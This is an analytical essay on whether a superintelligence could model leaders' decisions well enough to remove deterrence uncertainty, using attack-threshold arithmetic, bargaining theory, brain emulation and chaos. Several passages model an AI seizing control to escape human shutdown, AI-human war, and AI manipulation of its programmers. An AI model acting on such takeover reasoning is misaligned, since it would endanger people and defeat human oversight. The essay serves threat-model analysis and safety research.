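# Whether a superintelligence could predict a human adversary's decisions well enough to remove uncertainty about an attack

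## What it would mean to remove uncertainty about an attack

Deterrence is the practice of dissuading an adversary from attacking or taking some other unwelcome action. An 80,000 Hours interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on AI and nuclear deterrence explains that the adversary holds back because its aims seem to require too much sacrifice or look too uncertain, or because it expects penalties that outweigh the gains. Uncertainty about the other side's response is a large part of deterrence, because an attacker must consider the worst possible responses as well as the harmless ones. If the worst is bad enough, even a small chance of it is a reason not to attack.

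A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might change that. Some people suppose that it could model particular people (a president, a general, the head of an AI company) well enough to know their decisions in advance, and that the attacker would then have no reason to hold back. Others doubt that anything could predict a brain so closely, since brains may amplify tiny disturbances much as the weather does. How much this dispute matters depends on what an attacker needs to know and how sure it needs to be.

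The idea comes up in two settings. In one, an AI with goals of its own considers acting against humans, who might switch it off or fight it. In the other, a state that commands a superintelligence considers a first strike against a rival that might respond with nuclear weapons. In both, "the attacker" is the party considering the attack, and "the target" is the people or state it would attack.

A small literature already covers the case where the adversaries are states. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, draws a comparison with a hypothetical 1950s in which the United States had a finished intercontinental missile while the Soviets still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. Both sides would have been strongly tempted to strike first, the United States in order to act before the Soviets could diversify their forces. A LawAI commentary even claims that nuclear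 deterrence, rather than advanced AI itself, remains the most important element of the AI race between the United States and China.

### Will and ability

A target can hurt its attacker only if someone decides to respond and the response works. *Decision uncertainty* is uncertainty about what the target's decision-makers will choose, and *capability uncertainty* is uncertainty about what the target can do, including which of its weapons would survive or whether the off-switch still works.

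The chance of an effective response is the chance that the target's leaders order one, multiplied by the chance that such an order leads to an effective response. If the first is 60% and the second is 50%, the result is 30%. An attacker who wants to bring that down to 1% could either learn enough about the leaders to put the chance of an order at 2%, or cripple the target's forces until an order had less than a 2% chance of leading to an effective response.

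Most writing on AI and nuclear war concerns a state's ability to launch a *second strike*, a retaliatory nuclear attack after it has been struck. The Winter-Levy and Lalwani interview treats this ability as the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing the same episode, lists ways some theorists think AI could remove it: finding and destroying all of an adversary's weapons at once, disabling its command networks, or improving missile defence. None of these depends on predicting an adversary's decisions, and even a very close model of a president wouldn't reveal where the country's submarines are.

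But even if a state's weapons survive an attack, the attacker may not know whether the state would use them. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, Daniel Ellsberg (1968) argued that threats are inherently implausible because carrying one out usually leaves the threatener worse off, and may even be irrational. Nuclear retaliation is the extreme case. It can't restore the cities already lost, so an attacker may doubt that the surviving leaders would go through with it. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible anyway. Two of them rely on decision uncertainty, because the threatener either leaves the other side unsure of what would be rational or appears to be irrational. The second would fail against a predictor that could recognize feigned irrationality.

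The will to retaliate and the ability to retaliate overlap, because a retaliatory order passes through many officers, each of whom decides whether to carry it out. An attacker that relies on prediction may therefore have to model a chain of people, some of whom it has never heard of.

### The attack threshold

Let G be what the attacker gains if no effective response comes, and L what it loses if one does. Both count from the same baseline, which is how the attacker would fare if it did nothing. With r for the probability of an effective response, an attack is worth, on average,

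(1 − r) × G − r × L

and this exceeds zero only when

r < G / (G + L).

The fraction on the right is the *attack threshold*: the probability of an effective response above which attacking is worse than not attacking. If the attacker stands to lose ninety-nine times what it stands to gain (G = 1, L = 99), the threshold is 1%. (G and L measure how much the attacker cares about each outcome, so any dislike of gambling already sits inside them.)

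Cold War strategists sometimes used such numbers loosely. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) recalls a remark by Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, that a 5 percent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter a Soviet attack, but reassuring the allies took 95 percent. Read as a threshold, 5 percent means that Soviet leaders stood to lose nineteen times what they could gain. Healey's remark is only a rule of thumb, and Santoro and Glosserman think it has aged badly, because Russia, China and North Korea have since pressed their neighbours with provocations too small to draw a military response. The formula is consistent with this, because a small provocation puts little at risk, so L is small and the threshold is high.

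For an AI facing humans, the threshold could be higher still, because not attacking may also be dangerous. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models an AI that receives a fixed reward at every time step, discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, and faces a 1% risk per step that humans permanently shut it down. Cooperation is worth about 50 steps' reward. Seizing control ends the shutdown risk and is worth 99 steps' reward, minus any losses from the seizure, so it is the better choice for the AI if those losses are below about 49 steps' reward.

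Saklakov assumes that the seizure always succeeds, but the risk of failure, which matters here, is easy to add. Suppose that an attempt has no downside in itself and that a failed attempt means immediate shutdown. Then G is about 49, L is about 50, and the threshold is about 49%. An AI in that position would attack on slightly better than even odds, and would have much less use for a detailed model of anybody's mind. The figure depends on illustrative inputs and on an AI whose goals give no weight to harming people. (Saklakov also considers an aligned AI, which never attacks because it counts confrontation as an enormous loss.) Still, the gap between 1% and 49% is a reason not to assume that every attacker needs near-certainty, as a state with a great deal to lose does. A system that expects to be switched off soon might attack without it.

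There is an older threshold in nuclear strategy that looks similar and concerns a different fear. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, considered a Soviet leadership choosing between "Strike" and "Wait", where waiting carries some probability that the Americans strike first. The "critical risk" is the probability at which the two options look equally good:

(value of peace − value of striking first) / (value of peace − value of being struck first).

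For illustration, if peace is worth 0, striking first −20 and being struck first −100, the critical risk is 20%. If American forces were so exposed that striking first was worth −5 to the Soviets, their critical risk would drop to 5%, and an ambiguous radar warning might make striking look sensible. Ellsberg therefore favoured forces that are hard to destroy, such as Polaris missile submarines, which raise the Soviet critical risk without adding much to America's capacity to strike first.

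Here the attacker strikes when the probability is *above* the line, because it fears that the target will strike first. This is also decision uncertainty, so a good model of the target's leaders could remove a motive for war by showing that they had no intention of attacking. Ellsberg adds that a strike may come even when the calculation seems to rule it out, because the estimates may be wrong, circumstances may shift, and behaviour may be impulsive, badly coordinated or the unauthorised work of subordinates. All of these would also make retaliation harder to forecast.

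### How good a predictor has to be

With the 1% threshold, an attacker who knows only that r is 10% expects a payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99 = 0.9 − 9.9 = −9 from attacking, so it does not attack.

Now give the same attacker a perfect predictor. In nine cases out of ten it learns that no effective response would come, attacks, and gains 1. In the tenth it learns that one would come, and does nothing. Its expectation, before it consults the predictor, is +0.9. The target has the same people, the same weapons and the same one-in-ten chance of responding as before, and yet an attack that was a terrible bet has become a good one in most cases. (In the tenth case the attacker has no uncertainty left at all, and that is exactly why it stays home. Knowing the response and being safe from it are different things.)

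An imperfect predictor makes mistakes, and the dangerous mistake is to clear a target that would in fact respond. Suppose that the predictor recognises every non-responder but wrongly clears a share f of the responders. Among the targets it clears, the remaining probability of a response is

r × f / (r × f + 1 − r)

and to get this under the attack threshold the attacker needs

f < (G / L) × (1 − r) / r.

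The limits on f come out as follows, for three thresholds and three starting probabilities:

| Probability of an effective response before any prediction | Threshold 5% | Threshold 1% | Threshold 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | f below 47% | f below 9.1% | f below 0.90% |
| 50% | f below 5.3% | f below 1.0% | f below 0.10% |
| 90% | f below 0.58% | f below 0.11% | f below 0.011% |

Removing uncertainty about an attack means getting the remaining risk under a threshold, not reaching certainty. The accuracy this takes depends heavily on how likely the target is to respond. With a 1% threshold, an attacker can misjudge one responder in eleven if the target responds one time in ten, but only about one in nine hundred if it responds nine times in ten.

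The assumption that the predictor identifies every non-responder is generous, but it matters less than it seems. If the predictor identifies only half of them, the limits on f are also halved, and the attacker passes up some safe opportunities. An attacker who isn't in a hurry might accept that and wait for an occasion when the prediction is unusually firm.

A *point prediction* states the one thing a person will do, such as "she will not retaliate". The share of such predictions that are correct is a poor guide to how much risk remains. With r at 10%, a forecaster who always predicts "no response" is right 90% of the time but tells the attacker nothing new. Even 99% accuracy can be too low. If every error is a responder wrongly cleared, then f is 10%, the remaining risk is 1.1%, and the attack is worth 0.9 − 0.99 = −0.09, slightly worse than doing nothing.

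Probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often events happen, so that nine in ten events rated at 90% occur. An attacker who will act only if the remaining risk is below a threshold, such as 1% or 5%, needs calibrated probabilities to make that comparison. The forecasts must also separate leaders who would respond from those who wouldn't, sharply enough that some of the probabilities fall below the threshold. If one in ten leaders responds, a forecaster who answers "10%" for every leader in every crisis is perfectly calibrated, but an attacker with a 1% threshold who relies on those forecasts will never attack.

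The attacker would also have difficulty checking the system's reliability. To show from track record alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk of a response is under 1% when the system predicts none, the attacker would need 299 independent predictions of no response in a row, all correct (0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 5%). There haven't been 299 comparable nuclear crises. Confidence would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from correct predictions of the same person's smaller decisions, and the attacker would then be assuming that people behave the same way in a nuclear crisis as they do in smaller matters.

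### Deals as an alternative to attack

The analysis so far considers only attacking or leaving things as they are, but adversaries can also bargain. The standard model of that choice is in political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. War is also a gamble that destroys something, so there is normally a range of deals that both sides prefer to it, which makes it puzzling that rational states ever fight.

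Fearon finds two answers convincing. One is a commitment problem, where a good deal exists but one side would later have reason to break it. The other is private information combined with a reason to lie about it. Leaders know things about their own capabilities and resolve (their willingness to fight) that the other side doesn't, and each can hope for better terms by exaggerating. The distinction between capabilities and resolve is the same as the one between capability uncertainty and decision uncertainty. If both players in the $100 game feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both.

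Neither side has reason to believe what the other says about its resolve, so they can't remove this uncertainty just by telling the truth. A side with a predictor that could detect its adversary's resolve directly wouldn't have to rely on the adversary's word, but whether that would favour settlement or attack is disputed.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein (*AI and Society*, 2025), applies the bargaining model to AI and humanity. Let p be the probability that side A wins a war and d the share of total resources the war destroys. A can expect p(1 − d) from fighting and will accept no less in a deal. B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so it will let A have at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, A needs at least 0.4 and B will concede up to 0.6. (The preprint gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's payoff from war, not the share B would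 leave to A.) The width of the range always equals d, so the more a war would destroy, the more room there is for a deal.

In that calculation, both sides agree on p. If A rates its chances higher than B does, the range shrinks, and with d = 0.2 it disappears once A's estimate exceeds B's by more than 25 percentage points. For example, if an AI puts its chance of winning at 90% and humans put it at 50%, the AI will demand at least 0.72 and the humans will offer no more than 0.6. No deal is then acceptable to both, even if the AI's estimate is exactly right.

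Goldstein expects such disagreements because benchmark scores don't translate into odds of winning a war, there are no past wars between AIs and humans to learn from, and AI systems are hard to interpret and can behave in surprising ways in new surroundings. AIs and humans may also analyse the same data differently, and humans may refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but docile. Nearly all of this is human uncertainty about the AI. The mind-modelling argument concerns the AI's uncertainty about humans, so even if the AI could model humans perfectly, most of Goldstein's information problem would remain.

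His two other causes of war are commitment problems, which can operate even when both sides know everything. AI capabilities may grow quickly and in jumps, in which case humans can't trust a powerful AI next year to keep the bargain it struck this year. Some bargains would themselves shift power. For example, an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about rival states. It puts more weight on commitment problems than on private information as a reason to fear a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

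The other commitment problem in Goldstein concerns the limits that keep a war from becoming total. Human enemies have based such limits on obvious shared landmarks, such as a coastline, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. AIs may have no cities or civilians of their own, so these landmarks may not apply to both sides. Goldstein models the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side keeps to limits, it gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. With these values, restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Decision uncertainty is harmful here, and a well-founded prediction that the other side would hold back could keep a war from growing.

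Goldstein's diagnosis leads him to propose better measurement of AI capabilities, caps on their growth, AI systems that resemble humans more closely, and a place for AIs in democratic institutions. His analysis has two limits that matter for superintelligence. He sets aside the motives of particular leaders because there is little anyone can say about them in advance, but according to the mind-modelling argument, an AI could read those motives. He also restricts the model to AIs of roughly human-level power, arguing that strategic models don't apply to people who step on anthills. A big enough advantage in power shrinks L towards zero, which pushes the attack threshold, G/(G + L), towards 100%, so the attacker no longer needs to predict anyone.

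## The case that a superintelligence could model particular people

An attacker with a smaller advantage still has to work out what the target's leaders will do. The argument that a superintelligence could do this starts from the fact that the brain is a physical system. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) trace the idea to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, with whom they disagree. In 1814, Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the exact state of the world and could calculate its whole future. But being physical doesn't by itself make the brain predictable. The weather is a physical system too, and nobody can say whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months from now.

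Predicting a person does not always require simulating their brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, observe in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page of the book's online supplement, that your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of brains can. She does this without simulating any neurons, so human psychology must have some structure that a mind can learn from the outside. They also mention people with amnesia who tell the same joke several times, word for word. Small details of the situation must differ each time, so the brain is probably running a stable calculation that someone could in principle understand.

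Both examples involve familiar situations. A mother has watched her child for decades, and a patient with amnesia meets much the same morning again and again, but a president deciding whether to retaliate has probably never faced that choice before. The mother also has a human brain. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page by Heninger and Johnson, describes the best current way to predict someone as "empathetic inference", which means putting your own brain into a state like theirs and seeing what it does. An AI with a very different structure might not be able to do this. But a good predictor needn't resemble the thing it predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the stock market in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the supplement. The market has almost nothing in common with a brain, yet it forecasts short-term share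 prices across a huge range of companies better than any individual does.

The argument also holds that humans are probably nowhere near the limit of skill at predicting people. AI Impacts compares three games. Almost everyone can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so there is no room for improvement. Chess had a lot of room, and machines have been better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, however clever they are. People who expect a superintelligence to predict its adversaries think this skill is more like chess. Speed alone might help a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person. At that speed, forty years of studying one leader would take about a day and a half.

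There is some evidence against a large gap in predictive ability. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that raw intelligence matters less in jobs with long time horizons. AI Impacts replies that chief executives may have traded some intelligence for charisma, and that many things humans do badly don't look inherently unpredictable. I also think politicians' own test scores are weak evidence about how well anything could predict politicians.

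The definition of superintelligence doesn't settle whether such a system could model particular people, because it leaves open how far the system surpasses humans at any given task. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's chapter on cognitive superpowers, asks whether an agent could be good at predicting economies but not astronomical events. Similarly, an AI might be far better than humans at physics but only modestly better at reading people.

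### Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour

One way to model a leader is to infer what she believes and wants from what she has done, then use that to predict what she would do next. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that gives this method some support. Under the theorem, roughly, anyone who pursues some outcomes over others either does so inefficiently or behaves as if they had a set of probabilities and a utility function (a score for how much they value each outcome). People are often inefficient, so a good model of a leader would also have to include her characteristic mistakes.

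Suppose that a leader has faced four border incidents. Three killed nobody, and she let them pass. One killed several of her citizens, and she hit back. The attacker considers two hypotheses, which it thinks equally likely at the start: she is bold and hits back 80% of the time, or she is cautious and hits back 20% of the time. The probability of her record under each is

bold: 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.0064

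cautious: 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1024

Her record is sixteen times as likely if she is cautious as it is if she is bold, so the attacker now gives a 94% probability that she is cautious and 6% that she is bold. It estimates the probability that she will hit back next time as 0.94 × 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.8, or about 24%.

A third hypothesis is that she hits back 95% of the time when her citizens die and only 5% of the time when they don't. The probability of her record under this hypothesis is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If the attacker initially gives this hypothesis a probability of 20% and each of the others 40%, then after taking her record into account it gives 79% to the new hypothesis, 20% to "cautious" and 1% to "bold". It now puts the chance that she will hit back after an attack that kills some of her citizens at 80%.

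The same four incidents produced forecasts of 24% and 80%, depending on whether the attacker thought of the right explanation. The arithmetic is easy, so a superintelligence's greatest advantage might be in finding that explanation. It could consider far more explanations than a team of analysts and notice which details of each incident mattered. But even an attacker who was certain of the third hypothesis would face a 5% chance of retaliation for an attack that killed nobody. If its attack threshold is 1%, it would need an explanation that predicted the response with more certainty.

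Beliefs and goals are also hard to tell apart. The leader may have let three incidents pass because she wanted peace, or because she thought her army wasn't ready. If she wanted peace, she will probably hold back again, but if she was waiting for her army, she may fight as soon as it has rearmed. Her choices in the four incidents fit both explanations, so the attacker would need other evidence, such as her spending on weapons.

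### Learning from what a person has said and done

A statistical model can predict a person's decisions without explicit hypotheses. A developer would start with a general AI model trained on text by millions of people, then train it further on one leader's speeches, messages and recorded decisions. The developer would then describe a situation and ask the model for the probability of each response. Digital twins are an early form of this. They are AI models built from one person's data to answer or choose as that person would.

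A model that knows a great deal about people in general might need fairly little information about a particular person to predict their decisions. Minton (2026), in *What Claudes Notice About Humans*, relays the suggestion that language models may have psychological insights most people lack, because they have taken in far more human writing than anyone alive. He asked the AI model Claude for examples and published six, but this doesn't test whether the insights are true, let alone whether they would help predict a named person.

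To be useful to an attacker, the model has to give calibrated probabilities. The supplement *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* explains how training can encourage them. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time. If the developer rewards the model with the probability it gave to whatever happened, a model that always answers "100%" scores 0.8 on average, while one that answers "80%" scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the last term.) This reward encourages overconfidence. If the developer uses the logarithm of the probability instead, "80%" becomes the best answer. It scores about −0.50 on average, compared with about −0.93 for "99%", and "100%" scores minus infinity the first time it is wrong.

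Yudkowsky and Soares add that more data and computing power may be enough to fix a prediction mistake, because each prediction can be checked against what actually happened. That works well for predicting the next word of a speech, since there are millions of words to check, but there are no examples to check for a decision to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A model trained on a leader's speeches may also learn more about her speechwriters than about her.

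### Emulating the brain

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original would. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the main steps. Technicians scan a brain, perhaps by preserving it after death, cutting it into thin slices and imaging them with electron microscopes. Software uses the images to build a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections, then combines the map with models of how each type of neuron works. A powerful computer runs the resulting emulation.

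How powerful it must be depends on how much detail matters. AI Impacts gathers estimates that differ enormously:

| What the simulation has to track | Operations per second |
| --- | --- |
| Signals passing between neurons | 10¹² to 10¹⁷ |
| Some of the more complicated behaviour inside each neuron | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Proteins and other small structures in the cell | about 10²¹ |
| Random motion of individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

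When Anders Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled neuroscientists, most thought emulating a brain would probably take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second. A high-end AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 100,000 of them have enough raw speed for either of the first two rows of the table. The last row would take about 10²⁸ chips. Critics of emulation argue that chaos in the brain could make even the smallest details matter.

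Scanning is the more immediate problem for an attacker. The method Bostrom describes requires a dead brain, and no existing scanner can map every connection in a living one. A superintelligence might invent a better scanner, but it would still have to get the target country's president into the scanner. It could instead adjust an emulation of somebody else until the emulation behaved like the president, but this approach would depend on the same behavioural evidence as the other methods.

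Progress on much simpler brains has also been slow. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have known all the connections between them since 1986, yet as of 2023 nobody had produced a simulation that behaved like the worm. AI Impacts thinks this is partly due to a lack of funding and partly a sign that emulation is harder than people thought.

If emulation did work, an attacker could simulate the same attack repeatedly, starting the copy in the same state each time and recording its decision. A track record would need 299 test cases, too many to draw from history, but the attacker could quickly run that many trials on an emulation. The trials would show how the copy behaves, but no number of them could show that it accurately represents the leader. The copy would also need a convincing crisis to respond to, including advisers who argue with it and generals who answer the phone,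 so the attacker might have to emulate those people too.

### Whether there is enough data

All of these methods need information about the leader, much of which is private. *Thoughts on artificial intelligence* (2017), a blog post, objects that people communicate only a very small fraction of what they think, and that some of what they communicate is false, because political actors falsify data and people lie and cheat. An AI would have to work out which data to trust, and for that it would already need a good theory of the people who produced it.

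One reply, from a commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post, is that some conceptions of superintelligence include an advantage in collecting information as well as in processing it. An AI could also run experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very good prediction takes planning, because a predictor often has to design a test and see what happens. To predict a leader's decisions, an AI might arrange a small provocation or spread a false rumour and watch how she reacts. Such tests could put her on her guard, though, and her reaction to a small provocation may be a poor guide to how she would react to a large one.

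Some information about a person might eventually come directly from their brain. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) predicts that within a decade, systems that read from and write to the human brain will be among the most transformative uses of AI. The essay concentrates on medical uses, such as restoring communication to people who can't speak. A rival head of state, unlike these patients, would have no reason to cooperate with the device.

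The other reply is that a superintelligence might need less data than a human analyst would. If it already knew that leaders fell into about a thousand types, all equally common, it would need at least ten yes-or-no observations to identify one leader's type, because ten can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. An observer would learn much less from each real decision, since the same person may choose differently on different days. Even a superintelligence would need evidence, but a better starting theory would reduce how much the attacker needs, and choosing carefully what to observe would make each observation more informative.

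The objection is better supported at present, because leaders are known to keep secrets and deceive, while both replies depend on abilities that nobody has demonstrated. But the objection shows only that data is scarce, and nobody knows how much data a superintelligence would need.

### How much its proponents claim

The boldest version of the idea is a story that AI Impacts attributes to oral tradition, having found no written example. In the story, an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with nanofactories that have the power to kill everyone. Such a plan would require precise predictions about one person after another.

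Yudkowsky and Soares are much more cautious. Their book asks whether something that deeply understood brains could "hack" them, for example by making a person reliably remember an instruction that their boss never gave. They answer, "Maybe, maybe not. We don't know." They set the possibility aside and argue that a superintelligence would win without it. They do reject the idea that an AI must have some blind spot about people. *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?*, a very short page in the supplement, dismisses an "inability to understand love" as Hollywood logic. But predicting a particular choice would take much more than the absence of a blind spot.

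*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* also allows for limits. Yudkowsky and Soares write that we understand what fire is and how to control it, even though we may never be able to say which fragment of a log will become the first ember to float off to the west. In a footnote, they concede that even a simulation of someone's neurons might be unreliable if human behaviour turned out to be highly sensitive to heat. Similarly, a president's general attitude to war seems regular enough to understand, but whether she gives the order on one particular night could be hard to predict, like the first ember.

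Earlier writing by Yudkowsky and his colleagues is mostly about an AI's own operators. The research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, MIRI (2014), claims that an advanced AI's ability to solve problems depends on how well it models its environment, including its programmers' dispositions. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than a few approved kinds of model allow. Arbital lists the deception and manipulation of programmers among the dangers this might avoid. The proposal makes sense only if detailed models of people are possible and dangerous, but the page doesn't say how accurate they could become. A sceptical reply at the end of the page says it would be shocking if people gave up so much of an AI's usefulness for safety.

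Yudkowsky (2015) points out that an AI that predicts its operator's answers instead of asking for them might, after 99 simulated questions, predict how the operator would answer the next one if they had seen all 99. The real operator hasn't seen them and may answer differently. An attacker would have a similar problem in a long crisis, because a leader's last decision depends on everything that has happened to her since the crisis began, and the attacker would have to predict much of that too.

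Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes social and psychological modelling among the skills that would give an AI a "superpower" at manipulating people. He also worries about "mind crime", in which an AI studies human psychology by creating huge numbers of simulated people, detailed enough that they might be conscious, then destroys them when they are no longer useful. He presents this as a moral danger and doesn't claim that the simulations would reveal what a particular person is about to do.

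An attacker may only need to predict whether a president will order retaliation, not what words she will use or how long she will hesitate. Even people who expect superintelligence to be far more capable than humans may reject the idea that it could predict a person in that much detail. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post argues that there is ample room above human ability, but says that forecasting a specific person's exact thoughts and behaviour days ahead "would be a crazy thing to expect anyway".

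### Newcomb's predictor

Philosophers have discussed reliable predictors of human choice for decades, mainly because of a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. You face two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A being that is extremely good at predicting your choices has already put the million in the second box if it predicted you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

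If the predictor is right with probability p, and you treat your own choice as evidence of what it predicted, then taking only the second box is worth p × $1,000,000 on average. Taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Taking only the second box is therefore worth more whenever p is above 50.05%. The argument for taking both is that the money is already in place, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking one. Philosophers disagree about which argument is right.

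None of this is evidence that such a predictor could exist. Nozick asks the reader to suppose that the being has an excellent record, and doesn't explain how it achieves one. He also stipulates that the being leaves the second box empty if it predicts that you will randomize, which deals with people who try to beat it by tossing a coin. The puzzle is about what it would be rational to do if the predictor were reliable, so Nozick can stipulate its accuracy. Even a predictor that was right 51% of the time would make the two arguments conflict, and an attacker with a 1% threshold would usually need far more accuracy than that.

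## The case that brains cannot be predicted so closely

A thought experiment can stipulate a reliable predictor, but a real one would have to cope with chaos, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially. Even if the system's rules are simple and the predictor knows them perfectly, its forecasts eventually fail because it never knows the starting state exactly. If the brain is chaotic in ways that matter for decisions, extra intelligence may help an attacker much less than it would in chess.

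### Pinball and the value of better measurements

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works this out for a simplified pinball table. A ball moves without friction among three round posts, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the next. Suppose that the predictor's estimate of the ball's path is slightly off to one side. The real ball then hits the post at a slightly different point on its curve, where the surface faces in a slightly different direction, and the bounce doubles that difference in direction. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next post, the error has grown to at least

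(2 × gap / radius) × old error = (2 × 5 / 2) × old error = 5 × old error.

After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) has become 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a post, so the predictor can't tell whether the ball will hit the next post or miss it. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, determining the starting position more precisely than an atom's width would make the ball's velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the game more than 12 bounces ahead.

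One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objects that "chaotic" may describe the observer more than the system, since something with better instruments might track what humans can't. Better instruments help, but not much. A predictor that can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it on the fourth bounce. Atomic precision, which is a million times finer, extends the prediction by only eight bounces.

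Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues (1996), in *Predictability in the large*, give the general rule. If δ is the error at the start and Δ is the largest error the predictor can tolerate, it can see ahead for roughly

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow. The *Lyapunov time*, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Some researchers give the time "per bit" instead, meaning the time in which an error doubles. T is then the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings it takes to get from δ to Δ.

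A predictor that makes its measurements twice as precise can see only one doubling time further ahead, the time it takes errors to double, because the prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of precision. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* mentions that short-range weather forecasts seem to have improved linearly, and suggests this may be because forecasters used exponentially more computing power on a problem that got exponentially harder.

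The same arithmetic applies to brain tissue. A millionfold gain in precision offsets about 20 doublings of error. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), part of the same investigation by Heninger and Johnson, gives two measured doubling times. During an epileptic seizure, an error doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so a millionfold gain would extend a prediction by 6 to 10 seconds. In the inferior olive of guinea pigs, a part of the brainstem that helps to coordinate movement, errors double every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so the same gain would add only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

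Neither figure describes a normal brain making a decision. A seizure is a pathological state, and the guinea-pig neurons were in slices of brainstem kept alive outside the animal. There is no comparable figure for a president thinking about a war, and it would be hard to get one. *Presence of a Chaotic Region at the Sleep-Wake Transition*, which studies chaos in a computer model of a brain circuit, notes that Lyapunov exponents are very difficult to compute from biological data.

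AI Impacts also claims that, where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second. It seems to have mistaken one Lyapunov time for the whole prediction horizon. If errors grew at the seizure rate, a copy initially accurate to one part in a million would stay close for 6 to 10 seconds. But the extra seconds hardly matter to an attacker who has to commit hours before the target responds.

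### From atoms to whole brains

The random motion of atoms can change a leader's decision only if something amplifies it at every scale in between, from molecules to cells, circuits and the whole brain. If the noise averages out at some scale, a predictor can start from there and ignore everything smaller. Engineers build computers this way. A few stray electrons don't flip a bit, so a program run twice from the same state gives the same result. AI Impacts looked for a scale in the brain at which noise averages out like this.

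At the bottom, there is certainly noise. Atoms jostle with heat, and quantum mechanics makes some of their behaviour uncertain. AI Impacts argues that no superintelligence could track the heat motion in detail, because it could then sort fast atoms from slow ones and get useful energy for nothing, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. (Physicists usually put this more mildly. A being could make such measurements if it paid for them by giving off heat when it erased its records.)

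Some biological molecules outside the brain magnify quantum effects. A robin's magnetic compass seems to rely on pairs of electrons that stay in a delicate quantum state for at least 100 microseconds. Rod cells in the human eye respond to single photons, although the retina doesn't seem to signal the brain until nearly ten have arrived. AI Impacts knows of no evidence that anything similar happens in the human brain.

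The evidence for chaos is much better in single neurons. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the electrical impulse in a squid's giant nerve fibre have four variables and can produce steady, regular or chaotic activity, and experiments on the fibre show similar behaviour. Connecting neurons can create chaos or remove it. The guinea-pig neurons, for example, are coupled oscillators, and two oscillators that behave regularly alone can become chaotic together, like the two arms of a double pendulum. Other neurons are chaotic in isolation but not in a network.

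Sensory systems can switch between regular and chaotic activity. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds the same way to every flash. Above 9 flashes a second the response repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it is chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smells is normally chaotic, but when the animal smells something it has learned to recognise, the activity falls into a regular rhythm specific to that smell.

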